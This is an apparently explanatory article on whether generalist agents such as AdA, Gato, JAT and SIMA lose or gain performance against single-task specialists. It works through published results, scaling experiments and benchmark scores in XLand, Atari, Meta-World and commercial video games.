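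A longer memory didn't always help, however. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, and they did no better when the team extended their memory to 7,200 steps by storing only every fourth step. Training on up to 24 trials raised scores in later trials, and the longer memory then raised them further.

The Adaptive Agent team compared two pools of training tasks, one combining 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games and the other combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. At both network sizes, the agent trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, particularly at the 20th percentile. The difference was greater for the 75-million-parameter network. The team takes this as a sign that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool, learning its tasks in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

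**Complexity of tasks.** In the empty room, scores fell once the Transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters, even though the room offered more tasks (250 million) than the varied worlds (200 million). In the varied worlds, scores kept rising up to 75 million parameters, the largest size the team tried there. The evidence is weak, because the team lists only one network above 42 million parameters for the empty room and gave the two sets of agents different teachers. Still, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar in agents built on language models, where adding tasks brought almost no gain if there were few environments.

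Without a teacher, the 265-million-parameter Transformer did much worse than the 23-million-parameter one. When both spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating a trained 23-million-parameter teacher, the larger network did clearly better. A teacher also helped without an increase in size. A 23-million-parameter student did much better than its identically sized teacher, even when the student's total included all the teacher's experience. A third generation improved again, but by less. The team speculates that a network forms poor internal representations early in training and has trouble getting rid of them, and that a new network with a teacher avoids forming them.

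A researcher who had trained the two networks without a teacher might have concluded that extra parameters don't help on these tasks, or even hurt performance. A network can therefore score well below what its size allows, so we can infer capacity from scores only if the training method works at every size being compared.

### AdA and human players

The team recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written single-player tasks that AdA had not trained on. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks. Because people would remember a task they had already played, each person played every test task in only one version, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Before every trial, players had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules. They saw the world at 800 by 600 pixels, compared with 96 by 72 for AdA.

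Median scores rose with the number of trials for both the human players and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. The team also rescaled each group's scores by that group's best result, because some players had reported lag that may have lowered their scores. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AdA learns new tasks in about as many trials as people do, but it is weaker evidence about which of them plays better.

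AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. In *Spacer Tool*, the player must bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. Tasks like this are extremely rare in XLand's training distribution. Even a copy of AdA trained further on the hand-written tasks failed this one. It also failed *Transform to Transport*, where the player must turn an object into something it can carry safely and then turn it back. Showing AdA a person's successful attempt during the first trial didn't help with either task. But AdA solved a version of *Small Workstation* that people could not, in which the player must combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. The team thinks this was too hard to do with human controls.

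Two of the tasks differ only in the goal. In both, the player sees a yellow cube on the right and a black cube on the left, then loses sight of them and must choose a path. With few trials, AdA did better when the goal was the black cube than when it was the yellow one. It seems to have learned a preference for black cubes or for going left, which the goal input didn't fully override. A demonstration in the first trial largely corrected this. The median over 30 tasks doesn't show this difference between the two goals.

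### More tasks did not mean more goals

At a given network size, training on a larger pool of tasks raised the Adaptive Agent's scores on held-out tasks. The experiment didn't test for interference, which would lower the agent's scores on tasks it had already learned.

Suppose the agent trained on the smaller pool of tasks scores 0.9 on one of its training tasks, making a purple sphere, and 0.5 on tasks it has never seen. The agent trained on the larger pool might score 0.7 on both, which is 0.2 higher on the held-out tasks but 0.2 lower on the purple-sphere task. To detect that loss, the team would have had to score both agents on the same training tasks.

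The two agents probably also trained on about the same number of tasks. Each accepted task got 30 episodes of at least 75 steps, or at least 2,250 steps in total, so 25 billion training steps allow at most 11 million tasks. If trials varied evenly in length and number, the figure is nearer 1.3 million. Either way, each agent could train on only a small part of even the smaller pool.

If 1.3 million tasks were spread evenly, an agent would see each of the 4,000 worlds in the smaller pool more than 300 times, but each of the 50,000 in the larger pool about 26 times. That fits the team's explanation that the agents overfitted the smaller pool. It also means that the larger pool reduced repetition without giving the network many more tasks to hold at once.

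The larger pool added almost no goals either, because the smaller one already had 50,000 games, about 37 for every possible single-player goal. The extra games brought new rules and new combinations of objects. We can conclude that a network of fixed size benefits from pursuing the same goals in more varied circumstances, but we can't tell how much of its capacity an unfamiliar kind of goal would use.

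One result comes closer to comparing a generalist with a specialist. The team trained another agent only on single-trial episodes, and AdA scored as well as this agent on the first trial. Learning to improve over several trials therefore didn't measurably lower AdA's first-trial score. This may be partly because AdA doesn't give up early reward to explore when more trials are coming. It scored the same in trial 1 whether the episode had one trial or eight. The team says that this could be the best policy for these tasks or a flaw in the training, which also rewards early trials.

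### Smaller copies of XLand

DeepMind hasn't released XLand, so other researchers have built simpler versions. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moves XLand's goals and production rules to a two-dimensional grid that a single graphics processor can simulate at millions of steps per second. It provides sets of a million or more tasks at four levels of difficulty, with up to 18 rules per task. AdA always receives its goal, but the player in XLand-MiniGrid normally sees neither the goal nor the rules.

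Their baseline agent, which improves over repeated trials as AdA does, stayed far from optimal, especially at the 20th percentile. On the most difficult set, it was still well short of optimal after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA's main single-player agent had. When the team tested on types of goal left out of training, performance dropped sharply even on the easiest tasks. In another experiment, the agent could see the goal and rules and trained on 65,536 tasks at once. It solved new tasks with simple rules, though not optimally, but its 20th-percentile score was close to zero.

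These scores don't contradict AdA's. The baseline uses a plain recurrent memory, the kind that failed to adapt in XLand 2.0, and the team describes its method as greatly simplified compared with AdA's. The experiments show that plenty of tasks and experience don't produce a capable generalist on their own. The result for unseen types of goal also suggests that practice with some kinds of goal doesn't automatically carry over to others, which AdA's task-pool experiment could not show.

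Later papers use the same grid world to test other ideas. *ARM-FM* (2025) used 1,000 of its tasks to evaluate a method that gives agents a more informative reward signal. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the sequence of subgoals that solves each task and trains the agent on descriptions of that sequence.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison between learning one task and learning many in *XLand-100B*. They wanted complete records of agents learning nearly 30,000 separate grid-world tasks, but on the hardest tasks an agent starting from scratch sometimes earned no reward. So they first trained one network on about 65,000 tasks together for 25 billion steps, with the goals and rules visible. They then made a copy of it for each task and trained each copy for another billion steps with the goals and rules hidden.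 On 36 tasks with more than seven rules, the copies did better than networks trained from scratch.

Divided among 30,000 tasks, the shared training comes to about 830,000 steps per task, less than 0.1% of the billion that each copy of the network then used. Practice on many tasks therefore made hard ones learnable with little extra training per task. Each task ended up with its own copy, though, so this result doesn't show whether one network could keep all 30,000 skills.

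Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues also trained single networks on the recorded histories, using a method called Algorithm Distillation. The network learns to predict each next action in a record of another agent learning, and it can then use its memory to improve in the same way on a new task. On its training tasks, it did well when there were few rules and progressively worse as the number of rules grew. On unseen tasks from the easiest set, which had no rules, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The specialists that produced the records for that set averaged 0.915 by the end of training.

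That gap looks large, but limited capacity is only one possible cause. Each specialist had a billion steps to learn one task in its weights, while the generalist had to work out which task it faced from a limited amount of recent play. The specialists' average also excludes tasks on which they did badly, because the team discarded any with a final return below 0.3.

The dataset would allow a more controlled test. It holds 32 learning histories for each task, so a researcher could train one network on one history from each of the 30,000 tasks, and another of the same size on all 32 histories from about 900 of those tasks, which is about the same amount of data. Comparing their scores on the shared tasks would show how much training on the other 29,000 had lowered performance.

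## How well did Gato do each of its 604 tasks, compared with specialists?

DeepMind's XLand experiments never compared a generalist with a well-trained specialist of the same size. Reed and colleagues made that comparison for 51 of Gato's tasks, all Atari games, and reported scores for most of the other tasks. Gato's tasks range from captioning images to stacking real blocks and have less in common than XLand's games do, so we should expect the network to reuse less of what it learns from one task on another.

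### Everything becomes a token

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and like a language model it predicts the next token in a sequence. To make this work for a game console or a robot arm, the team turned every input and output into tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as a joint angle, goes onto a logarithmic scale between −1 and 1 and then into one of 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 up. A reading of 0.5 becomes token 32,710 and a reading of 5 becomes 32,825, so small values get most of the bins.
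- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 80 by 64 pixels takes up 20 places in the sequence.

A recorded game is then one long sequence: what the player observed at a step, a separator, the action it took, the next observation, and so on. Training minimises

L = − Σ_l m_l log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

where s_l is the token at position l, and m_l is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 if it is an observation. If the recorded player pressed "fire" and Gato gave that button a probability of 0.5, the step adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. Reward affected training only through the choice of recordings, because the team kept episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return.

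Training ran for a million updates, each using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens. It took four days on 256 TPU chips.

### A demonstration in place of a stated goal

Many of Gato's tasks share the same body and the same kind of input, so the network needs some way to identify the current task. An XLand agent received its goal as a matrix. Gato has no goal input, so the team used prompting, which means putting part of a recording at the front of the sequence. They did this for a quarter of the training sequences, using an episode of the same task by the same expert. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode and so showed what success looks like. In tests, Gato gets the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration before it starts the task. For example, a recording of an arm closing a drawer shows that the task is to close the drawer, not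 open it.

XLand's matrix defines which outcomes earn reward, and changing one entry produces a new goal. Gato is instead prompted with a demonstration, which shows only one way of succeeding, so it has to infer the others. Giving Gato a new goal therefore requires a recording of some agent achieving it. Even a recording may not be enough, because in early tests on new environments Gato did not do significantly better with a prompt than without one. The team therefore fine-tuned the network to add tasks.

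Prompts may matter little for familiar tasks too. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, trained a similar agent, JAT, without prompts. A single frame is enough to identify an Atari game, and therefore its goal. The only group of JAT's tasks that could be ambiguous was Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm performs 50 different manipulations. The team trained one network on ten of these without indicating the task, and its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was still 97.6% of the expert score.

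The environment fixes the goal in most of Gato's tasks. A new task usually brings new images, a new body or new controls as well as a new goal, so each task probably demanded more of Gato than a new goal alone would have.

### What the 604 tasks are

Reed and colleagues list 604 tasks, of which 596 are control tasks and eight are collections of text or captioned images. Almost all the control tasks come from fixed benchmarks that other researchers had built. Some of these benchmarks vary the scene; the 16 Procgen games, for example, generate new levels. BabyAI comes closest to XLand, because its grid-world levels give the agent instructions in a small artificial language, but Gato trained on nothing like XLand's space of generated goals.

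The total of 604 also includes several versions of some tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent moves simulated bodies, has about 30 tasks but accounts for 110 of the 604, because the team included versions with images, with sensor readings and with randomly altered physics. Another 38, from the Modular RL benchmark, use three simulated bodies with various limbs removed.

### Scores by domain

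The team scored Gato over 50 episodes of each simulated task, on a scale where 0% is the score of an agent acting at random and 100% is the expert's best average over a long run of its recorded episodes. Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 tasks, about three quarters of the total.

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's score (%) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2 | A program with extra information about the level |
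| DM Lab (3D navigation and tool use) | 254 | 91.4 | One agent trained on 18 of the levels together |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0 | Reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's state |
| DM Manipulation Playground (simulated arm) | 4 | 83.8 | An agent trained from human demonstrations |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0 | Reinforcement learning |
| Control Suite, sensor readings | 30 | 63.6 | Reinforcement learning |
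| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9 | A separate agent for each body |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8 | A separate agent for each game |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0 | A generalist stacking agent |
| Atari, additional games | 28 | 57.8 | A separate agent for each game |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 | A separate agent for each game |
| Control Suite, images | 28 | 26.3 | Reinforcement learning |

The mean of the twelve domain scores is about 65%. If every task counts equally, the mean rises to about 76%, and without DM Lab it falls to 62%. DM Lab has a large influence on any mean that counts every task equally. Its expert was a single agent trained on 18 levels, which the team also recorded on 237 levels it had not trained on. Gato's 91% there means that it copied another generalist well, not that it came close to a specialist.

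Gato's scores also varied widely within some domains, which the averages don't show. On Meta-World, Gato passed 50% of the expert score on 44 of the 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. On the 30 Control Suite tasks with sensor readings as input, it scored above 80% on 18 and below 50% on about nine. It played 23 of the 51 Atari games at least as well as the average human, and scored more than twice as high on 11 of them.

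### Three network sizes

Reed and colleagues trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the same data and compared them after equal numbers of tokens. They scored each network by the mean of its domain averages. The score rose from the smallest network to the middle one, which has 4.6 times as many parameters, and again from the middle one to the largest, which has 3.2 times as many. The team calls the improvement significant, but it plotted the results as curves and did not state how much the score rose at either step.

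Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, tested a similar increase in model size. They trained one transformer on recordings of 41 Atari games and measured its scores as a percentage of a human player's. With 40 million parameters, the interquartile mean was 95%, averaged over five training runs that differed by about 5 points. With 200 million it was 126%, from a single run, so five times the parameters raised the score by about 31 points.

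In both experiments, the larger networks also needed more computation per token. Generalists improve as they grow, but neither team trained specialists at each size, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap between generalists and specialists shrinks.

### Gato against specialists

The experts in the table are various reference agents, many of which learned by trial and error from far more experience than Gato's recordings contain. For a fairer comparison, the team trained two specialists by imitation, as it had trained Gato, with the same type of network. Each specialised in a whole domain rather than a single task, so both are generalists on a smaller scale.

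The Atari specialist had 1.18 billion parameters, the same as Gato, but trained only on the 51 Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 games over 500 test episodes per game, and Gato reached human level on 23. The experts that supplied the recordings were below human level on the seven games where the specialist fell short, so the specialist reached human level on every game where the experts did.

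The Meta-World specialist learned all 50 tasks with only 79 million parameters. Over 500 episodes per task, it succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average and in at least 78% on every task. The 96.6% average can't be compared directly with Gato's 87.0%, because Gato's figure is a share of the expert's reward, not a success rate, and Gato also had access to the simulator's internal state. The specialist's results still show that a small network can learn 50 manipulation tasks, at an average of 1.6 million parameters each, and do nearly all of them well.

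For other tasks, the team compared Gato with published agents:

| Test | Gato | Specialist | Episodes for Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| BossLevel, the hardest BabyAI level | 75% | 77% and 90%, for two agents trained on this level alone | 50 |
| Stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes, real robot | 50.2% | 49.0% | 200 for each of five sets of blocks |
| Stacking blocks of familiar shapes, real robot | 75.6% | 74.6% | Not given |

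The BossLevel specialists each learned from a million demonstrations, while Gato had about 100,000 for that level. The robot specialist, BC-IMP, also learned by imitation, and the team gives no parameter count for it. With 1,000 test episodes in all, chance alone would move Gato's average on unfamiliar shapes by one or two points, so the results there don't show a difference between Gato and BC-IMP. HyperAI's leaderboard *Skill Generalization On Rgb Stacking* lists the results for each set of blocks. Gato was ahead by 11 points on one set (50.5% against 39.3%), behind by 6 on another, and within two points of BC-IMP on the other three.

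The averages for familiar shapes are just as close, but the gaps on individual sets of blocks are larger. In HyperAI's *Skill Mastery On Rgb Stacking*, Gato trails BC-IMP by 17.6 points on the first set and leads by 16.8 on the fifth. Those figures come from an earlier version of Gato's network. On this task, at least, Gato did no worse on average than BC-IMP, even though it had also learned several hundred other tasks.

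### Why did Gato fall short on Atari?

Reed and colleagues mention several possible limits, including the size of the network, its short context, and imitation without reinforcement learning. The quality of the demonstrations could matter too. We can set aside some of these as explanations for the drop from 44 games at human level to 23, because the Atari specialist had the same number of parameters and the same type of network, also learned by imitation, and presumably used the same recordings. The main difference is that Gato had 553 other tasks to learn. On average, it reached human level on one fewer game for every 26 tasks added.

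The remaining explanations are that Gato lacked the capacity for so many tasks or that it trained too little on each game. Only 9.5% of its training sequences came from these 51 games, while the specialist could train only on them. The team doesn't report how long the specialist trained. A rough calculation makes undertraining somewhat less likely. Gato trained on about 50 billion Atari tokens, and the recordings contain only 1.26 billion, so it went through them about 40 times. It saw only about a quarter of its DM Lab recordings, yet scored 91% there.

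The size experiment supports the capacity explanation but doesn't settle it. A larger network may score higher at an equal number of tokens because it has more capacity, or because it learns more from each token. Lee and colleagues saw this faster learning directly on Atari. Training the 1.18-billion-parameter network for much longer would have distinguished the two explanations. If its Atari scores had stopped rising well short of the specialist's, capacity would be the more likely cause.

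Gato sees at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and one image can take more than a hundred, so in some environments it sees only a few steps of play. This may lower its scores. On the Control Suite, it scored 63.6% with sensor readings and 26.3% with images, but images are also harder to interpret, and the two scores are relative to different experts. Other results suggest that context length matters less. On the real robot, the team cut the context to a single step so that the network could keep up with 20 actions a second, and Gato still matched BC-IMP. JAT's context covers 19 times as many steps of an Atari game as Gato's does, but its average Atari score was 31.1% of the expert's, against Gato's 30.9%. JAT has less than a sixth as many parameters, though, which may have cancelled out a benefit from the longer context. Its experts also differ from Gato's, and Gallouédec and colleagues ask readers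 to treat the comparison with great caution.

**Demonstrations and reward.** An agent that only copies recordings tends to play about as well as the players it copies. This explains the seven Atari games where the specialist stayed below human level. Lee and colleagues trained networks on the same recordings with and without reward information, so their experiments can partly show whether reward information would have helped Gato.

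Their recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert. Plain imitation of such a mixture produces mediocre play. So they labelled each step with the return, the reward that the recorded player went on to collect, and trained the network to predict first the return and then the action that went with it. At test time the program favours high returns. It picks a return R with a probability that depends on

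log P(R) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

where P(R) is the network's own prediction, κ is 10, and returns run from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100. Suppose the network gives a return of 20 a probability of 0.5 and a return of 80 a probability of 0.1. The second term is 3.3 for the first and 8.3 for the second, which multiplies the odds of the higher return by e^5, or about 148. Between those two, the program now picks 80 about 97% of the time and asks the network for an action that fits it. A return that the network considers almost impossible still has almost no chance.

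With 200 million parameters, this method beat plain imitation on 31 of the 41 games. It scored 126% of human level, against an average of 101% in its training data. Training on only the best 10% of episodes, a filter like Gato's, improved plain imitation, but it remained behind the network trained on all the recordings with their returns. So Gato, which also learned from filtered recordings without return labels, could probably have played better at the same size.

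*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports something similar for robots. Generalist policies pretrained on a large dataset improved on many tasks at once when trained further with reward. Imitation without reward is therefore a plausible reason for the gap between Gato and its experts, but it can't explain why Gato did worse than an Atari specialist that also learned without reward.

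### Later agents trained on recordings

Single-game specialists still did best in Lee and colleagues' comparison, and the performance of their 200-million-parameter generalist varied widely from game to game. It scored 5 points in *Bank Heist*, where another multi-game network, which had learned by trial and error, scored 1,070. In *Atlantis*, the generalist scored 3.1 million and the other network scored 980,000.

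JAT covers more kinds of task. It trained on 157 control tasks, along with text and captioned images, for nine days on eight graphics processors. Most of its experts were true specialists, such as one agent per Atari game, each trained for two billion steps. Over 100 test episodes per task, the interquartile mean was 99.0% of the expert score on BabyAI, 84.8% on a set of 11 simulated bodies, 65.5% on Meta-World and 14.1% on Atari. Scores on single tasks varied even more. JAT scored 90 against the expert's 98 in *Boxing*, but 9 against 703 in *Breakout*. On Meta-World, it opened doors almost perfectly but learned nothing on the basketball task.

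Gallouédec and colleagues also ran a small experiment that measured the gap between specialists and a generalist more directly. They trained ten separate JAT networks, one for each of ten Meta-World tasks, and a single network for all ten. The separate networks did only slightly better. The single network's plain average fell more than its interquartile mean, because it often failed on a few tasks that it could not tell apart from others. The gap therefore came mostly from failures to recognise the task, which a clearer goal input might fix.

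The full JAT scored 65.5% on Meta-World, compared with about 98% for the network trained on ten tasks. If those ten were typical, JAT lost about 32 points when it also had to learn 147 more tasks and text. As with Gato, we can't tell how much of the loss came from limited network capacity and how much from each task getting a smaller share of the training.

Another of the team's experiments shows that adding a training objective can raise the network's scores. On six tasks, JAT learned to predict the next observation as well as the next action. With a weight of 0.005 on the new objective, its score rose from 94.5% to 99.1%, but with a weight of 0.5 the objective hindered learning. Predicting observations presumably teaches the network things about the environment that also help it to act.

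Newer agents play far more games, but comparisons with specialists have become rarer. *NitroGen* (2026) describes one network trained by imitation on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. A program inferred from the videos which buttons the players pressed. The published comparison is with networks trained from scratch on games that NitroGen had not seen, so it measures how well the training carries over, not whether adding more games made the network worse at the others. Many systems that handle a long list of tasks don't share weights across them. For example, the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that DreamerV3 uses one training configuration for more than 150 tasks but learns a separate model for each.

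*Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) does put a generalist and specialists side by side, although its subject is the control of a robot's body and not play. The generalist is one policy that can take its commands in several different forms, or control modes, while each specialist handles one. The scores are errors in following recorded human movements, so lower is better:

| Movements | Error | Specialists | Generalist |
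|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Horizontal motion | 0.120 | 0.129 |
| Training set | Turning | 0.480 | 0.497 |
| Held-out set | Horizontal motion | 0.217 | 0.212 |
| Held-out set | Turning | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| Second collection | Horizontal motion | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Second collection | Turning | 0.511 | 0.497 |

The specialists' errors were 3 to 7% lower on the movements they had trained on, but no lower on held-out movements from the same collection. The researchers suggest that a specialist learns more easily because its setting never changes, and that it may also overfit its training movements. If overfitting is the reason, comparing them only on the training set would overstate how much the generalist loses by sharing its weights. Gato's comparisons on Atari and Meta-World all used tasks from the training set.

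## Does a SIMA agent trained on many video games beat one trained on a single game?

Abi Raad and colleagues found in 2024 that a SIMA agent trained on many games beat single-game specialists in all seven environments they tested. Gato, in a similar comparison, did worse on Atari than a specialist with the same number of parameters. The amount of training data may explain the difference. The Atari specialist had many recordings of its own games, while SIMA's specialists probably had too few, and footage from other games could make up part of the shortage.

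### From the screen to the keyboard

SIMA plays a game through the same interface as a person. It receives the images on the screen and a typed instruction such as "go to the spaceship", and it outputs key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's code or internal state. Commercial games don't pause while a network computes, so the team trained SIMA to choose actions for a moment slightly after the latest image it had received.

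The paper describes seven commercial games and four research environments. In *No Man's Sky* the player flies between planets and mines them. *Valheim* is a survival game set in a world of Norse myth, and *Satisfactory* is about building factories on an alien planet. In *Goat Simulator 3* the player is a goat that headbutts things. The research environments are simpler. For example, Playhouse is a generated house full of objects, and in Construction Lab the agent builds structures out of blocks.

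An XLand goal is a formula that a program can check at every step, whereas a SIMA goal can be any sentence, such as "see if you can jump over this chasm". Commercial games have no general way to check whether the player has done what the sentence asks. The team trained SIMA by behavioural cloning on recordings of people, mostly with instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out. Some people played freely, then watched the recording and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions while the other played.

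The network contains two models pretrained on other data, one that matches images with text and one that predicts the next frames of a video. The team trained both further on game footage. New transformer layers combine their output with the instruction and a memory of earlier steps, and a final network chooses the next eight actions at once.

When SIMA plays, the team also strengthens the influence of the instruction with a technique called classifier-free guidance. The network scores the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and the agent acts on

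guided score = s(image, instruction) + λ [s(image, instruction) − s(image)]

where s is the score before it becomes a probability and λ sets the strength of the correction. Say the instruction is "turn left". With the instruction, the network might give left a score of 1.0 and right 0.5, and without it 0.2 and 0.6. At λ = 1 the guided scores are 1.8 and 0.4, so the odds of turning left rather than right rise from about 1.6 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Scoring twice adds a fixed amount of computation to every action. In three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without guidance, though still better than an agent that received no instructions at all.

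### Deciding whether SIMA succeeded

The team tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven environments: Playhouse, WorldLab, Construction Lab, *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim*, *Satisfactory* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The research environments detect success automatically. In *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, a program reads the messages that appear on screen when a player collects something or opens a menu. For other tasks, people who had played the game for at least 16 hours judged a video of the attempt, usually with five judges per video.

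Judges failed an attempt if the agent did something irrelevant before carrying out the instruction. Many of the research tasks include a decoy object, and an agent that touches it fails immediately.

A test of instruction-following also has to use tasks that the agent can't guess from the scene, as it could if it saw a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. To check whether SIMA relied on its instructions, the team trained a copy that never received any language. This copy gathered resources or wandered about, and scored far below the other agents. On a separate set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, it succeeded 11% of the time, against 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players. Some of the human failures came from strict marking, for example when a player opened the starship menu before recharging a mining tool.

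SIMA did better in Playhouse and WorldLab than in the commercial games. *One Agent, Many Environments*, a short account of the paper, reports a 40% success rate for SIMA in *Goat Simulator 3*. Combat, tool use and building were among the hardest skills, and the team thinks tasks that need precise control or spatial understanding are harder in general.

### One generalist against seven specialists

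The main SIMA agent trained on nine environments, all those in the paper except *Hydroneer*, a mining game, and *Wobbly Life*, a game about doing odd jobs. The team also trained a specialist for each of the seven test environments. Each specialist had the same design as SIMA, including the two pretrained vision models, but learned to act only from recordings of its own environment. All the agents trained for 1.2 million steps except the *Goat Simulator 3* specialist. The team had few recordings of that game and worried that the specialist would overfit them, so they tested it every 200,000 steps and kept the best version, which came at 400,000 steps, a choice that favoured the specialist.

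SIMA's 67% average lead over the specialists counts each environment equally. SIMA beat each specialist in that specialist's own environment. Marino (2024), in *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, a talk by a member of the team, describes positive transfer in all seven environments. The SIMA paper plots each lead as a bar and gives its p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance if the two agents were equally good. The p-values range from 0.0002 to 0.036. The team trained each specialist only once, so an unlucky run could have weakened any one of them. But if the generalist and the specialist were equally likely to win in each environment, the generalist would win all seven only once in 128 times.

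A 67% lead is relative, so its size in percentage points depends on the specialist's score. If SIMA's 40% success rate in *Goat Simulator 3* was 67% better than the specialist's, the specialist succeeded 24% of the time. Both agents would then have failed most of the tasks, with SIMA 16 percentage points ahead. That is an average gain of 2 points for each of the eight environments added to the specialist's one.

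### Leaving one game out

The team also trained agents on all the environments but one and tested each on the missing one. The chart in Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) compares these agents with the others, averaged over the seven test environments:

| Recordings the agent learned to act from | Score relative to the specialist |
|---|---|
| The test environment only (the specialist) | 100% |
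| All nine environments | About 165% |
| All except the test environment | About 90% |
| All nine, with no instructions | Just over 30% |

A SIMA agent trained only on other games did nearly as well at a new game, on average, as a specialist trained on that game alone. The specialist did well on actions peculiar to its game and less well on common ones. The other agent could go down a hill or find an object by its colour, because those skills appear in many games, and most games use the left mouse button to grab things. An agent trained on both sets of recordings could learn both kinds of skill, which would explain why it did much better than either.

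Marino notes that success varied across the unseen environments in this average. It was especially high in WorldLab, where many test tasks need only general skills and the software has much in common with the other research environments. In some cases, the vision models had trained on footage from the game left out of the agent's training, which complicates the comparison. They had not trained on footage of *Goat Simulator 3*, however, and the agent without training on that game still performed comparably to the specialist.

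These agents could also have shown directly how adding a game affects performance on the others. Each had trained on eight environments, and SIMA on nine. Comparing an eight-environment agent with SIMA on the eight they share would show whether training on the ninth helped or hurt, and by how much. Abi Raad and colleagues report the eight-environment agents' scores only on the game each had not trained on.

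### Shared skills or more data?

SIMA trained on more recordings, and more varied ones, than any specialist did. To separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity, the team would have needed to train a specialist on as many recordings of one game as SIMA had of all its games combined. That specialist might have beaten SIMA at that game.

The training schedule suggests that the specialists were limited mainly by data. If SIMA divided its 1.2 million training steps evenly, it spent about 133,000 on each environment, a ninth of what most specialists spent on theirs. The team weighted the recordings, so the real shares would have differed, but the generalist still did better with less training on each game. More training on the same few recordings can even make an agent worse. This seems to have happened in *Goat Simulator 3*, where the specialist performed best after only a third of its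 planned training.

An agent limited by its data gains from any recordings that teach a skill it needs, and it may have plenty of unused capacity. SIMA's result is therefore weak evidence about how many parameters a game takes up. It does show that adding games to the training set can improve performance without a larger network or more recordings of each game, although people had to play and annotate the added games.

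Pretraining explains less of the 67% lead, because the specialists had the same vision models as SIMA. Those models had trained on footage from several environments, so the specialists also benefited a little from other games. SIMA itself did much worse overall with an ordinary vision network trained from scratch, although the difference was not statistically significant in three of the seven environments.

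### What SIMA 2 changed

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. The SIMA Team chose it because an agent in a real-time game has to respond quickly. The model writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a program turns the text into key presses and mouse movements.

The first stage of training mixed gameplay with the ordinary training data for Gemini models. Most of the gameplay came from people, as before. People don't write down their reasoning as they play, so the team took a relatively small number of good recordings and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, add reasoning and dialogue that fitted what the player saw and did. This synthetic data taught the agent to connect a conversation with the actions that follow from it.

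The second stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that detects success. The team asked people to explore from random points in the games and suggest tasks. It then ran the success-detecting functions over its recordings of human play. If a function detected that a player had just gathered wood, for example, a state from shortly before that moment could become the start of a "gather wood" task. The team dropped tasks that a person couldn't finish within a time limit.

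SIMA had learned language from scratch, so it knew only the words in its recordings. SIMA 2 started with Gemini's understanding of language. Its gameplay training used only English instructions, but it also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and it interpreted pictures of an axe and a tree as a request to chop down a tree. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. It needed no extra gameplay training to understand these new ways of stating a goal. However, Gemini models without the gameplay training could barely play at all, and the training made SIMA 2 somewhat worse at reasoning tests.

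### A harder test

The team made its tests much harder for the second agent. A message now often has to stay on the screen for several seconds before the task counts as done, which rules out some accidental successes. Some tasks limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing, to test whether it can detect that it has finished. Many more tasks are chains of instructions, and the agent must complete every one. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would complete a chain of three about half the time.

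The SIMA Team notes in its announcement of SIMA 2 that SIMA scored lower on the new tests, so we can't compare scores from the 2024 paper with SIMA 2's. On the new tests, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's average success rate and came close to experienced human players. *Google’s SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, a press report, gives success rates on complex tasks of 31% for SIMA and 71% for people. If these are averages on the new tests, SIMA 2 scored about 62%, nine points below people.

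The human players had the same time limits as the agents, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. People often lost time because they weren't yet paying attention or the connection lagged. Their scores without a time limit are therefore a better guide to what is possible.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA in every environment in the human-judged tests and in nearly all of them in the automatic tests. In many environments it nearly matched the human players. The improvement was substantial in the commercial games, which have more varied scenery and more complicated menus than the research environments.

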